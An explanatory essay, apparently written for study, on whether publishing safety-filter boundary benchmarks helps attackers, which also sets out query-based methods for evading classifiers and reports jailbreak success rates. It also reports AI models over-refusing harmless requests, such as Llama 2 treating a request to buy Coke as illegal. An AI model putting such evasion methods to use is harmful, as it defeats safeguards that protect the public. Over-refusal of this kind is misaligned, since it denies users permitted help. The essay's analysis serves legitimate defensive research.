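# Does Publishing Precise Decision-Boundary Benchmarks Help Attackers Evade AI Safety Filters?

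## Safety filters, decision boundaries and the benchmarks that test them

An AI safety filter is software that blocks harmful requests to an AI system, or harmful answers from one. Some filters are separate programs, called classifiers, that sort inputs into categories and sit between the user and the model. Others are part of the model itself, because developers train large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to refuse certain requests. Both kinds can mistakenly block a harmless input (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). Over-refusal is a general tendency to block harmless requests.

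Researchers measure these mistakes with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs labeled with the right answers. Most filters handle obvious cases correctly, so some researchers build boundary benchmarks, made mostly of cases close to the line between allowed and blocked. But anyone can read a published benchmark, including people who want to get harmful requests past the filter. A list of cases that a filter gets wrong helps its developer repair it, and it may help an attacker too. How much it helps either depends on exactly what the researchers publish.

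### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers calculate a score before classifying a text. In the configurable filter described in *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a language model reads the text and must begin its reply with either "safe" or "unsafe". The filter takes the probability of "unsafe" as its score, s(x), compares it with a threshold τ between 0 and 1, and blocks the text if the score is high enough. Anthropic's filter for answers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), calculates a new score at each token (a word or part of one) and cuts the answer off when a score exceeds the threshold. OpenAI's free moderation service returns a separate score for each category of harm. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, a frame from a war film is flagged for violence with a score of 0.86 but not for graphic violence, where it scores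 0.38.

Whoever runs the filter chooses the threshold τ. A higher threshold lets more through, so false positives fall and false negatives rise, and a lower one does the reverse. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, measured this trade-off on public collections of email, using Claude Sonnet 4 to score the emails. Their stricter control on false positives cut the false-positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8%, and the share of bad emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. In a stream of 10,000 emails of which 200 are bad, that would mean about 314 fewer false positives and about 13 more bad emails getting through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed email does.

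Operators can defend more than one way of choosing a filter's threshold. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives two thresholds for each filter it trains. One maximises the sum of the share of harmful inputs caught and the share of harmless inputs passed. The other is set at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the filter catches every known example, however many harmless inputs it also blocks. Companies with a lot of ordinary traffic can't block many harmless inputs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) notes that production filters run at a small false-positive rate for this reason, and it also shows that some filters give operators almost no choice of threshold. One filter it tested, which reasons in words before giving a verdict, put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. Under a 1% limit on false positives, that filter kept only about a tenth of its ability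 to catch harmful content.

Widely used filters make quite different trade-offs between false alarms and misses. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared several on identical items. ShieldGemma raised false alarms on 3.8% of harmless items and missed 50.2% of harmful ones, while WildGuard had 13.1% false alarms and 10.9% misses. Those two could be similar filters with different thresholds, but a threshold alone can't explain why Aegis did worse than WildGuard on both counts, with 18.7% false alarms and 16.7% misses.

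### The policy line and the decision boundary

The policy line is the limit of allowed content as the developer or a benchmark's author defines it, usually in words. The decision boundary is where a particular filter actually switches from allowing to blocking. For a scoring filter, it is the set of inputs at which s(x) crosses τ. This boundary is a by-product of training, and it moves whenever the developer retrains the filter or changes the threshold.

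A model's decision boundary can differ from the policy line, as a question about soft drinks shows. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2, then Meta's newest open model, "Where can I buy a can of coke?" The model replied that the question contained a harmful and illegal request, and that it could not help anyone obtain illegal substances. No sensible policy forbids buying a soft drink, so the question is a false positive, a request that the policy allows but the filter blocks. A false negative is a request that the policy forbids but the filter allows.

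*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) uses two functions to separate the policy from the model's behavior. T(x) is 1 if an input belongs to the harmful set and 0 if it does not. B(x) is the model's probability of refusing that input, from 0 to 1. T changes from 0 to 1 at the policy line, while B rises gradually, usually starting with harmless inputs next to the line.

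Developers also disagree about where the policy line belongs, often for good reasons. López-Ávila and colleagues give the example of a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant that share one model but need different lines on elections. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about graphic violence and sexual content. It avoids the line by using 179 weapons-related requests that any public chatbot should refuse. Benchmarks that test requests near the line can only measure error against a particular policy, so some of the errors they count may be what the developer intended.

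The decision boundary can also be irregular among similar prompts, so that a model accepts one wording of a harmless request and refuses a close paraphrase. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) took 2,000 prompts from existing collections, generated five rewordings of each, and kept about 10,000 prompts that passed checks for meaning and harmlessness. Two of the models they tested, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, refused 499 and 500 prompts respectively. They compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. By their measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals were severely inconsistent with those neighbours, against 0.4% of Qwen's. These percentages exaggerate a modest difference, because the two models' average scores are 0.74 and 0.67 and the cut-off for "severe" is 0.75. The finding that models treat close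 paraphrases differently doesn't depend on the cut-off, and an overall refusal rate hides it.

### What a boundary benchmark contains

Test authors focus on cases near the boundary because errors are concentrated there. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined an intervention meant to make three models refuse harmful prompts more reliably. The harmful prompts that the models still answered after the intervention scored closer to the classifier's threshold than the ones it corrected. The harmless prompts that the models newly refused also scored closer to the threshold than those they continued to answer.

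The basic unit of these benchmarks is the minimal pair, two nearly identical inputs of which a filter should allow one and block the other. The idea comes from general language testing. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to edit existing test items slightly so that the correct answer changes. If a caption correctly says that two dogs face each other in a photograph, changing "two" to "three" makes it false. Formally, a contrast set is any sample of correctly labelled inputs within some small distance ε of the original. A model passes only if it gets every input in the set right. No sample covers every input within that distance, so passing proves little, but failing shows that the model's boundary is in the wrong place.

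Gardner and colleagues distinguish contrast sets from adversarial examples. An adversarial example changes the input so that the model's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same. In a contrast set for a safety filter, the two halves of each minimal pair lie on opposite sides of the policy line, so their correct answers differ. An evasion, like an adversarial example, crosses the filter's decision boundary while staying on the harmful side of the policy line. Knowing where a policy draws its distinctions may therefore help someone get past a filter, but it is not the same as knowing how to do so.

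XSTest, from 2023, applied this design to chatbot refusals. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 in each of ten types, such as words with two meanings, figures of speech and violence inside video games. They then made minimal edits to produce 200 unsafe counterparts, so that "kill a Python process" (a programmer's term for stopping a program) pairs with "kill a person". The benchmark tests for both unnecessary refusals and unsafe compliance. With Meta's original system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), Llama 2 complied fully with none of the unsafe prompts but flatly refused 38% of the safe ones. Mistral 7B flatly refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts and 23.5% of the unsafe ones. Adding a safety instruction raised those figures to 9.6% and 87.5%. A model's own refusals have no numerical threshold to adjust, but they involve the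 same trade-off between blocking unsafe requests and allowing safe ones.

XSTest soon became easy for newer models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of test prompts to get more and harder ones. One language model wrote toxic requests and rewrote each as five borderline but harmless ones, and a panel of three other models voted on whether the results were harmless. This gave 80,000 borderline harmless prompts, with 600 toxic ones as a control. An example calculation in the paper suggests that nearly 2% of prompts that pass such a panel could still be toxic, and so mislabelled. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89.

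OR-Bench also has a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts, which Cui and colleagues picked because at least three of the largest or newest models had refused them. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which still uses both benchmarks, describes this subset as the one closest to the safety decision boundary. Gardner and colleagues had advised against choosing items this way because it biases the test towards the quirks of particular models. It also means that the published items reveal where several real systems make mistakes, as well as where the policy line runs. These mistakes are false positives, which are of little use to an attacker. A collection of harmful prompts selected because leading filters missed them would be more useful.

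Recent designs generate harmful and benign examples together in one set. López-Ávila and colleagues study political persuasion, where an operator may want a model to refuse targeted manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. They turn each harmful prompt into a harmful paraphrase and a benign counterpart on the same topic. For testing, they apply the same method to a separate, earlier set of prompts, which gives 1,539 harmful items and 1,539 benign ones. These pairs are less closely matched than XSTest's because they can differ by more than a word or two. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) trains a filter on pairs that use the same sensitive vocabulary in both examples, so that it can't succeed by spotting keywords. *SafetyPairs* (2025) contains more than 1,500 pairs of images that differ only in the feature that a given safety policy forbids.

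### Five things that can be published

Debates about "releasing a benchmark" tend to run together several kinds of information. A reader learns different things from each.

| What is public | What a reader learns about the policy line | What a reader learns about the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|
| The written policy | The rule, in general terms | Only where the developer was aiming |
| Labelled items | Where particular inputs fall, in the author's view | Nothing directly, until someone runs the items through the filter |
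| Overall scores | Nothing new | How often the filter departs from the line, but not on which inputs |
| Item-level results for a named system | Where particular inputs fall, if the labels are included | Which of those inputs the filter gets wrong |
| The filter's scores or thresholds | Nothing new | How close each input comes to the boundary |

Developers already publish some of this. OpenAI's moderation guide describes each category in words and includes rulings on odd cases. For example, hateful content aimed at chess players counts as harassment, not hate. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) adds an accuracy figure for each category, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Per-category figures give a rough idea of where a filter is weak, but the document contains no item-level results or thresholds.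 The service returns numerical scores to anyone who submits an input, but a contributor to *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, complained that users have to guess the cut-off.

Sharma and colleagues published examples from the written rules behind Anthropic's classifiers. The rules permit explaining high-school chemistry, for instance, and forbid acquiring restricted chemicals. Anthropic generated training data from these rules, so the examples are weak evidence of where the decision boundary lies. The paper omits some details of the system to protect its security.

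Academic researchers often publish item-level results. Röttger and colleagues released every model response they collected. *HELM Safety*, a Stanford project by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, evaluated 24 named models on five benchmarks, including XSTest, and published transcripts alongside the totals. When a system is open to the public, getting item-level results from labelled items can be very easy. Inspect Evals' *XSTest*, part of a UK government collection of ready-made tests, lets anyone run the whole benchmark against a chosen model with a single command.

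Such results also go out of date. Llama 2's developers dropped its system prompt after an early version of the XSTest paper and other criticism, and flat refusals of safe prompts fell from 38% to 14%. OpenAI warns customers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and that rules built on the old scores may need recalibration.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 harmful borderline items and a filter blocks 920 of them. The overall score gives a miss rate of 8% but doesn't show which items got through. Item-level results identify the 80 misses. The labelled items alone don't, because all 1,000 carry the same label, but anyone who can run them through the filter can reproduce the item-level results with at most 1,000 queries, where a query is one input submitted to see how the filter responds. Publishing the filter's scores would also show how close each miss came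 to being blocked. With a threshold of 0.5, a small adjustment would fix a miss at 0.48, while a miss at 0.03 suggests a type of harm that the filter hardly detects.

The developer can run the labelled items privately on its own filter, so once it has them, it gains little when someone else publishes the 80 misses. Publication helps people without easy access to the filter, such as outside researchers, customers comparing products, and attackers. An attacker's gain is also limited, because some of the 80 may be inputs the developer meant to allow, and others may get past one filter but still face a second one or the model's own refusal.

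The effect of publishing a benchmark therefore depends on what it adds to the resources attackers and defenders already have. An attacker can usually read the written policy and test borderline requests against the filter. Publication helps the attacker if an item, result or score reduces the number of queries needed or exposes misses the attacker would not have found anyway. A developer already has private tests and records of its own traffic, so the defensive benefit is the number of errors that the developer and other defenders find and fix because the benchmark is public, and would otherwise have missed or found later.

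## What defenders gain from fine-grained benchmarks

Developers can't fix errors they don't know about, and a broad safety test can miss many of them. López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to refuse requests for political manipulation. After one version of this training, the model's rate of unsafe responses on three general collections of harmful prompts fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the model also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%, a problem that developers would have missed if they had looked only at the general collections. Some of the apparent gain in safety may therefore come from refusing more prompts of every kind.

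Developers can just as easily overlook the opposite mistake, a model that refuses too few unsafe requests. *PsychoSafe* (2026) fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to make its refusals psychologically informed. The new model handled the kinds of request in its training data well and rarely refused harmless prompts. However, it refused only 17.0% of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, while the original model had refused 59.0%. Without those prompts, the researchers could have released the new model without noticing that it was much more permissive than the original.

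### What an average hides

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, October 2026) audited HELM Safety, the Stanford leaderboard, using psychometrics, the statistical methods behind school exams and personality tests. The audit covered the responses of 81 models to the four HELM datasets that plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests. On three of the four, average pass rates were between 0.92 and 0.94, which leaves little to distinguish one model from another. The fourth, HarmBench, a 2024 collection of harmful requests, had a pass rate of 0.67, and the rest of the audit used 398 of its 400 items.

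The auditors wanted to know whether a single quantity, a model's general tendency to refuse harmful requests, could explain which models passed which items. In the basic version of their method, the probability that model i passes item j is

P(i passes j) = σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)).

Here θ_i is the model's tendency to refuse, b_j is the difficulty of the item, and a_j is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. σ turns any number into a probability. More complex versions give each model several values of θ, one for each type of item. The auditors fitted each version to 80% of the responses and used it to predict the other 20%.

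Predictions were more accurate with three values of θ per model than with one. The three values were for direct requests, requests placed in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The best single-θ version had a prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) of 0.322, which means it typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 72%. The three-value version had an error of 0.258, or about 77%.

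The copyright items differed most from the other two types. Models' scores on them correlated at only 0.45 with their scores on direct requests, whereas scores on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, which has little to do with recognising harm. When they removed the copyright items, separating the other two types still improved the predictions, but only slightly (from 0.293 to 0.278). The audit is therefore strong evidence against averaging copyright with everything else, but weaker evidence that refusal of harmful requests is several different things.

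Two models with the same HarmBench score can need different repairs, and only item-level results show which. Item-level results also make comparisons between developers fairer. When the auditors matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall score, 13 items still showed a difference between the two companies. When they matched the models on their scores within each of the three item types, one item did. Most of the apparent differences may come from the mix of item types in the overall score. However, this kind of matching can also hide real differences, and the comparison included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. The pass rates also depend on a strict rule that a response passed only if two AI judges both gave it a perfect rating.

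The unsafe half of XSTest is one of the three easy datasets. At those pass rates, an average model fails 12 to 16 of the 200 prompts, too few to rank the leading models reliably. Yet the same prompts exposed the damage in the *PsychoSafe* model. Developers can use an old boundary benchmark to check each new version of a model long after the benchmark stops being useful as a leaderboard.

A false-positive rate can hide differences too, as it did when Mistral 7B refused prompts whose close paraphrases it had accepted. Anonto and colleagues also looked at which kinds of prompt produced these contradictions in Mistral:

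| Reworded prompts, all close in meaning to the original | Share refused | Refusals that were severely inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk, similar wording | 4.2% | 59.4% (19 of 32) |
| Low-risk, different wording | 6.4% | 27.3% (3 of 11) |
| Risky-looking, different wording | 9.8% | 27.8% (5 of 18) |

Anonto and colleagues conclude that refusals of risky-looking prompts are more coherent than refusals of low-risk ones. But their figures suggest that similar wording contributes more to inconsistency than low risk does, because the two groups with different wording have nearly the same rate of inconsistency regardless of risk. Both explanations are tentative, since each group contains so few refusals. Either one still gives Mistral's developer something specific to test, which an overall false-positive rate does not.

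### Training on boundary pairs

Once developers know roughly where a model goes wrong, they can train it on more examples from the same area. López-Ávila and colleagues tested this with their pairs of harmful and benign political prompts. They instructed Qwen3-8B to refuse the harmful prompts and kept the 32,405 refusals that passed an automatic check. They then trained one version of the model on these refusals alone and another on the refusals plus 4,986 benign counterparts. For the benign prompts, the training kept the model's answers close to its original ones. The researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights and compared the two versions after four passes through the data.

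They tested both versions on a separate set of test pairs. Adding the benign counterparts cut refusals of benign prompts from 32.94% to 4.16%, but refusals of harmful prompts also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model refused 443 fewer benign prompts and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones, a ratio of about seven to one. Many operators would accept that trade-off for political persuasion, but probably not for weapons.

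The result covers one topic and mostly one model. The test prompts also came from the same kind of generator as the training prompts, and the researchers did not finish checking for near-duplicates between the two sets. The improvement might be smaller on requests written by real users.

Two details affect what is worth publishing. First, the improvement came from adding benign prompts, which are of little use to an attacker, though the test set still needed harmful prompts to reveal the drawback. Second, the answers mattered as well as the prompts. In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues kept almost the same prompts but replaced answers from an outside dataset with answers that Qwen3-8B had written itself and a filter had checked. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.20% to 5.20%. Either the new source or the filter could be responsible, but a developer who receives only the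 prompts can still have their own model write the answers and then filter them.

### Comparing developers

A test that uses only harmful requests is a poor guide for customers choosing a model. On *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates new test items automatically, the Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% for safety but answered only 78–84% of benign questions near the boundary. Across all the models tested, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more benign ones, with a rank correlation of 0.836.

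That trade-off is not universal. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmful and benign instructions for a robot that assists patients, and found no correlation between following harmful instructions and refusing benign ones. Over-refusal was rare, though Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the benign instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%. Other Claude models, GPT-5 and the better Gemini models were among the least likely to follow harmful instructions, yet they refused far fewer benign ones. A developer whose model over-refuses can't assume that safety requires it, and paired items let customers distinguish over-refusal from safety.

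The testing company Artificial Analysis applied the same principle to the market as a whole when it launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026, which it describes in *Toward a safer future*. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives refusal more weight. It includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise come top. Both sets of requests cover the same types of harm.

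Four of its five components are public evaluations: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. The company tests proprietary models through their developers' services, and open-weight models (which anyone can download) on its own computers without separate safety classifiers. This setup reflects what a determined person could do with each model. It is less informative for a business that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filter.

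FORTRESS, whose prompts concern national security and public safety, is only partly public. *FORTRESS* (2025) explains that experts wrote the harmful prompts, each of which has a benign partner, and four to seven questions per harmful prompt for judging whether a response was harmful. Scale AI's FORTRESS leaderboard uses both published prompts and a private set. The security company Gray Swan goes further on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, publishing results for each named model but keeping its benchmark items private, so customers can compare models without seeing the prompts. In November 2026, for example, it reported that single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon.

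### The limits of public items

Scale AI and Gray Swan both say they keep items private to prevent contamination, the leak of test items into training data. A model trained on the test may score well without improving at the task. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much this can raise scores on six mathematics and science benchmarks. A small model averaged 42.5% after training on 15,000 unrelated examples. It averaged 53.3% when trained instead on a slightly smaller set that included three copies of every test item.

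Contamination can happen by accident. *PsychoSafe* found that 37 of the 440 basic prompts in SORRY-Bench, a public test of refusals, were also in its own training data, because both drew on the same public sources. *PsychoSafe* left those prompts out of its evaluation, but a team that hadn't checked for overlap would have reported an inflated result.

Safety filters may have a more serious version of this problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available filters on prompts from public collections and on 145 new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. The most accurate filter overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% correct to 33.8%, while another lost only 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests contamination as a cause. The small sample can't explain a drop of 57 points, since its margin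 of error is about 8 points. But the new prompts also differed in kind from the public ones, so some of the drop may have been because they were harder.

Contamination also prevents developers from getting two of the benefits of publication, training data and test data, from the same item. Once an item is in the training data, it no longer shows how the filter handles unfamiliar cases. Researchers can avoid this by generating new items for each test, as *SSP-Bench* does. When it compared rankings from new items with rankings from fixed public tests, most models changed position, by 2.65 places on average and 7 at most. Contamination could explain some of that movement, as could differences between the questions.

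Labels are a harder problem because people disagree most about the cases that boundary benchmarks collect. Hollinsworth and colleagues built ClearHarm after finding that earlier datasets labeled as harmful many requests that a developer's policy might allow, such as medical advice and arguments for extreme political opinions. They also found many dual-use requests, where a legitimate question would get similar information. Refusing such a request prevents little harm, and a model that answers it has not necessarily failed. When they tested jailbreaks on their own clearly harmful requests, many that had looked very effective on older datasets were much less useful.

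ClearHarm solves the problem by avoiding disputed cases. Artificial Analysis similarly limits the first version of its Safety Index to harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response to them is a matter of judgment. This makes the scores easier to defend, but it also means the index doesn't cover political persuasion, which is the subject of the boundary-pair study and the area where a developer most needs to know how a model treats similar requests. A developer whose policy on such a topic differs from the benchmark's would have to relabel the items before using them, or risk training its filter to enforce someone else's rules.

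Even correctly labelled items can make a filter look better than it is. Existing tests often consist of obviously harmful requests, which, as Young notes, a well-trained model would probably refuse without any filter. Testing one prompt at a time can also miss harm spread over many requests that each look harmless. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) introduced the Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses tests to measure this in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, and found that defences that take a user's history into account show promise. More minimal pairs won't help with this kind of misuse, however precisely they trace the decision boundary for single prompts.

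### Who needs to see the items

Developers need a benchmark's items to train their own filters and find errors in them, but the items don't have to be public. If the benchmark's owner gave the harmful items privately to every company that runs a major filter, those companies could make the same repairs as after a public release.

Smaller teams would lose more, because a university group or a start-up might not be on an owner's list of recipients. *PsychoSafe* and the boundary-pair study both relied on public collections. Publishing only the benign items would partly help these teams, since benign prompts produced the improvement in the boundary-pair study. They would still need harmful test items, or an owner willing to run the test for them, to measure how many harmful requests their models now let through.

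Public scores are enough for comparing products if people trust whoever produces them. Kaiyom and colleagues launched HELM Safety in 2024 partly because existing evaluations made that trust difficult. The UK's AI Safety Institute had recently published results for five models without naming them. Independent evaluators had also tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, but the wider research community had no way to corroborate the results. Private tests with named results, like Gray Swan's, identify the models, but outside researchers still can't corroborate the scores.

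Outsiders can check some claims without reading any prompts. The main calculations in the HELM Safety audit used a table of which models passed which items, plus each item's type and each model's developer. Stewart and colleagues say others could run both of their tests on any benchmark with published item-level responses. Stanford's AIMS lab already distributes such data, including 81 models' results on the 450 prompts by Röttger and colleagues and on 995 adversarial prompts in *Anthropic Red Team*. In principle, a benchmark's owner could publish such a table with numbers in place of the prompts. Auditors could still check whether a total score mixes unrelated behaviours, and attackers would see which numbered items a model fails but not the prompts themselves.

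Outside readers can't check the labels in a private benchmark, because they have to see a prompt to judge whether a model should refuse it. Hollinsworth and colleagues could criticise the earlier datasets because they had access to them. A benchmark's owner could invite auditors to read private items, but it would then be choosing its own critics. Public release lets people with different policies and expertise object to labels without asking permission, and labels near the policy line are the most open to dispute.

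## How much search a published boundary example saves an attacker

Publishing a benchmark also gives attackers its examples. How much that helps them depends on how hard it would be to get the same information by testing the filter. Computer scientists have studied this question since the early 2000s, mostly with spam filters in mind, and for some kinds of filter they can prove how many queries an attacker needs.

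### An attacker who knows the whole filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter uses naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that scores each feature of a message, such as the presence of a word, by how much more common it is in spam than in ordinary mail. It adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer knows all the scores and the threshold. Getting a message through is worth a fixed amount to the spammer, but each change to the message has a cost, because a heavily altered advertisement sells less.

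Suppose a message is 3 points over the threshold. One change removes 3 points and reduces the spammer's gain by 5. Two other changes remove 2 points and 1 point, and each reduces the gain by 1. The spammer makes those two changes, but only if getting through is worth more than 2. With thousands of features, finding the combination that reduces the gain least is a version of the knapsack problem, which has no known fast exact solution. Dalvi and colleagues give a practical algorithm that gets as close to the best combination as the spammer likes.

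This spammer never has to query the filter, so a published benchmark would save no search. The developer can run the same calculation to predict the spammer's changes, and Dalvi and colleagues used it to build a filter that accounts for those changes.

### An attacker who can only send queries

Real attackers rarely know that much. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) models an attacker whose only feedback is whether the filter blocked each message they submit. The attacker starts with one blocked message, one allowed message and an ideal message x*, which they would send if there were no filter. Lowd and Meek named the attacker's task adversarial classifier reverse engineering.

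The attacker's cost function measures how far a message x is from the ideal one:

a(x) = Σ c_i |x_i − x*_i|

Here x_i is the value of feature i and c_i is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the lowest cost of any message that the filter allows:

MAC = min a(x), over all x that the filter allows.

An attack is efficient if the number of queries it needs grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square of the number of features, rather than exponentially.

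Lowd and Meek proved that an efficient attack exists against any linear filter whose features vary continuously. A linear filter adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The attacker first finds a minimal pair across the filter's own decision boundary, meaning two messages that differ in one feature and get different answers. The attacker then measures how far each other feature has to move to change the answer, which reveals its weight, and alters whichever feature has the most effect relative to the penalty for changing it. The penalty reflects how much a change makes the message less useful to the attacker. The resulting message's total penalty is at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any ε the attacker chooses, though a smaller ε takes more queries.

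Filters that only record whether each word is present are harder to reverse engineer. Even determining whether a given word ever affects the result can be intractable. But an attacker doesn't need to know that to evade the filter. If every change counts equally, an efficient attack can still find an allowed message with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

For some filters, no efficient attack exists. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that blocks every message except two. An attacker who knows only the less useful of the two can find the other only by luck or by an exponentially long search.

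Lowd and Meek also tested their method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median attack took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and on which words the simulated attacker could use. Attacks typically changed 10 to 34 words, and more than half came within 17% of the fewest changes needed. In 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, the attacker never found a first pair, because the rules allowed swaps only between words in the body of the two starting emails. A published pair from the same filter would have let those attacks begin. Lowd and Meek thought that a different pair of starting emails would probably have worked too.

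### Evasion without reconstructing the boundary

An attacker who wants one message to get through doesn't need to know where the rest of the boundary lies. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) proved this in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* for filters in which either the blocked inputs or the allowed inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set. In a linear filter, both sets are convex. The proof also covers many anomaly detectors, such as one that allows anything within a fixed distance of normal traffic.

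Suppose the blocked set is convex and the attacker has the cost function above. The messages that cost at most C form a diamond around x*. With D features the diamond has 2D corners, and each corner changes just one feature. If the filter blocks every corner, convexity guarantees that it blocks everything inside the diamond, so the minimal cost is more than C. If it allows any corner, the minimal cost is at most C. The attacker can therefore home in on the minimal cost by repeatedly testing a value of C between the known limits. The number of rounds is

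L = log₂[ log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) ], rounded up,

where C⁻ is the cost of the cheapest allowed message found so far, and C⁺ is a cost up to which the filter blocks everything.

The simplest version of this search takes at most 2D queries a round. A more efficient version needs roughly L + √L·D queries in total. Nelson and colleagues also proved that any method needs at least D or L queries, whichever is larger, to guarantee finding a message that evades the filter with close to the least possible change.

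| Type of filter | Attacker's cost | What yes-or-no queries can guarantee | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, continuous features | Weighted sum of changes | Within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum, efficiently | Lowd and Meek |
| Linear, features present or absent | Number of changes | Within a factor 2, efficiently | Lowd and Meek |
| Any logical rule on features present or absent | Most realistic costs | Nothing efficient in general | Lowd and Meek |
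| Convex blocked set | Weighted sum of changes | Within 1 + ε, in roughly L + √L·D queries | Nelson and colleagues |
| Convex blocked set | Straight-line distance | Within 1 + ε only with a number of queries exponential in D | Nelson and colleagues |
| Convex allowed set | Weighted sum of changes | Within 1 + ε with high probability, in roughly D⁵ queries | Nelson and colleagues |

With 1,000 features, a tolerance of 10%, and a known allowed message whose cost is 1,024 times the lower limit C⁺, these formulas give a search of seven rounds. If a benchmark supplies an allowed message with 1/32 of that cost, the search takes six. The saving is small because the starting cost enters the formula through two logarithms, and the attacker still has to test the other directions.

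However, many attackers don't need the optimal message. If a published message that the filter misses already does what an attacker wants, the attacker doesn't need to search at all. Such a message can therefore save far more searching than an example that only helps locate the boundary.

### Counting the queries

Suppose that, in a simplified linear spam filter, 1,024 small steps lead from an allowed message to a blocked one, and the filter's decision changes once along the way. An attacker can find the change by testing the middle step, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating. Each query halves the range, so the search takes ten queries. An ordinary published boundary pair that straddles the change saves the attacker those ten queries.

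If a full search needs 1,000 such line searches, one for each feature, it takes 10,000 queries. Fifty useful pairs save 500 of those queries, or 5%.

The percentage saved depends on how many unknowns the attacker must solve for, because the number of steps in each line search cancels out. A linear filter with 1,000 features has 1,000 unknowns, ignoring the overall scale of the weights. Each message known to lie on the boundary gives one equation in those unknowns, even if it isn't on a line the attacker planned to search. Fifty independent equations are therefore 5% of what the attacker needs, and 1,000 would reveal the whole boundary without any queries. If only 100 features mattered and the attacker knew which ones, the same fifty pairs could save half the search.

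The calculation rests on several assumptions, and relaxing them moves the result in both directions:

- The pairs must be independent. Twenty-five variations on one theme, which is how XSTest arranges its safe prompts, may tell the attacker little more than two or three would.
- The pairs must still be accurate. A cautious attacker would check both halves of each pair, which costs two queries and reduces the saving from 500 to 400. If the developer has retrained the filter, some of the pairs will fail the check.
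- The attacker must want a complete map. Someone looking for a single evasion may need far fewer than 10,000 queries, and the fifty pairs may be irrelevant to that evasion or may point straight to it.

The value of the 5% saving depends on the price of a query. At one cent per query, avoiding 500 queries saves $5, which would hardly affect anyone's plans. At $10 per query, it saves $5,000. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, a spammer attacks only when the gain exceeds the cost, so a $5,000 saving matters to an attacker who is close to breaking even and makes little difference to others.

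The pairs can be much more valuable when queries are limited. An attacker with only 200 queries can complete 20 line searches. With fifty pairs from the benchmark, the same attacker knows 70 crossings instead of 20. The percentage of a full search that the pairs save is therefore a misleading measure of their value to an attacker who could not have finished that search.

Monitoring has a similar effect. If the crossing is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, the filter blocks about half of the queries in a binary search, so an attacker with fifty published pairs avoids about 250 blocked requests that might have led to a suspended account. Nelson and colleagues note that a search starting from the attacker's ideal message makes the attacker's intentions easier to infer. Reading a benchmark leaves no trace in the filter's logs. The evidence on how many queries attackers have needed against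 deployed AI filters, and what those queries cost, comes more from recorded attacks than from theory.

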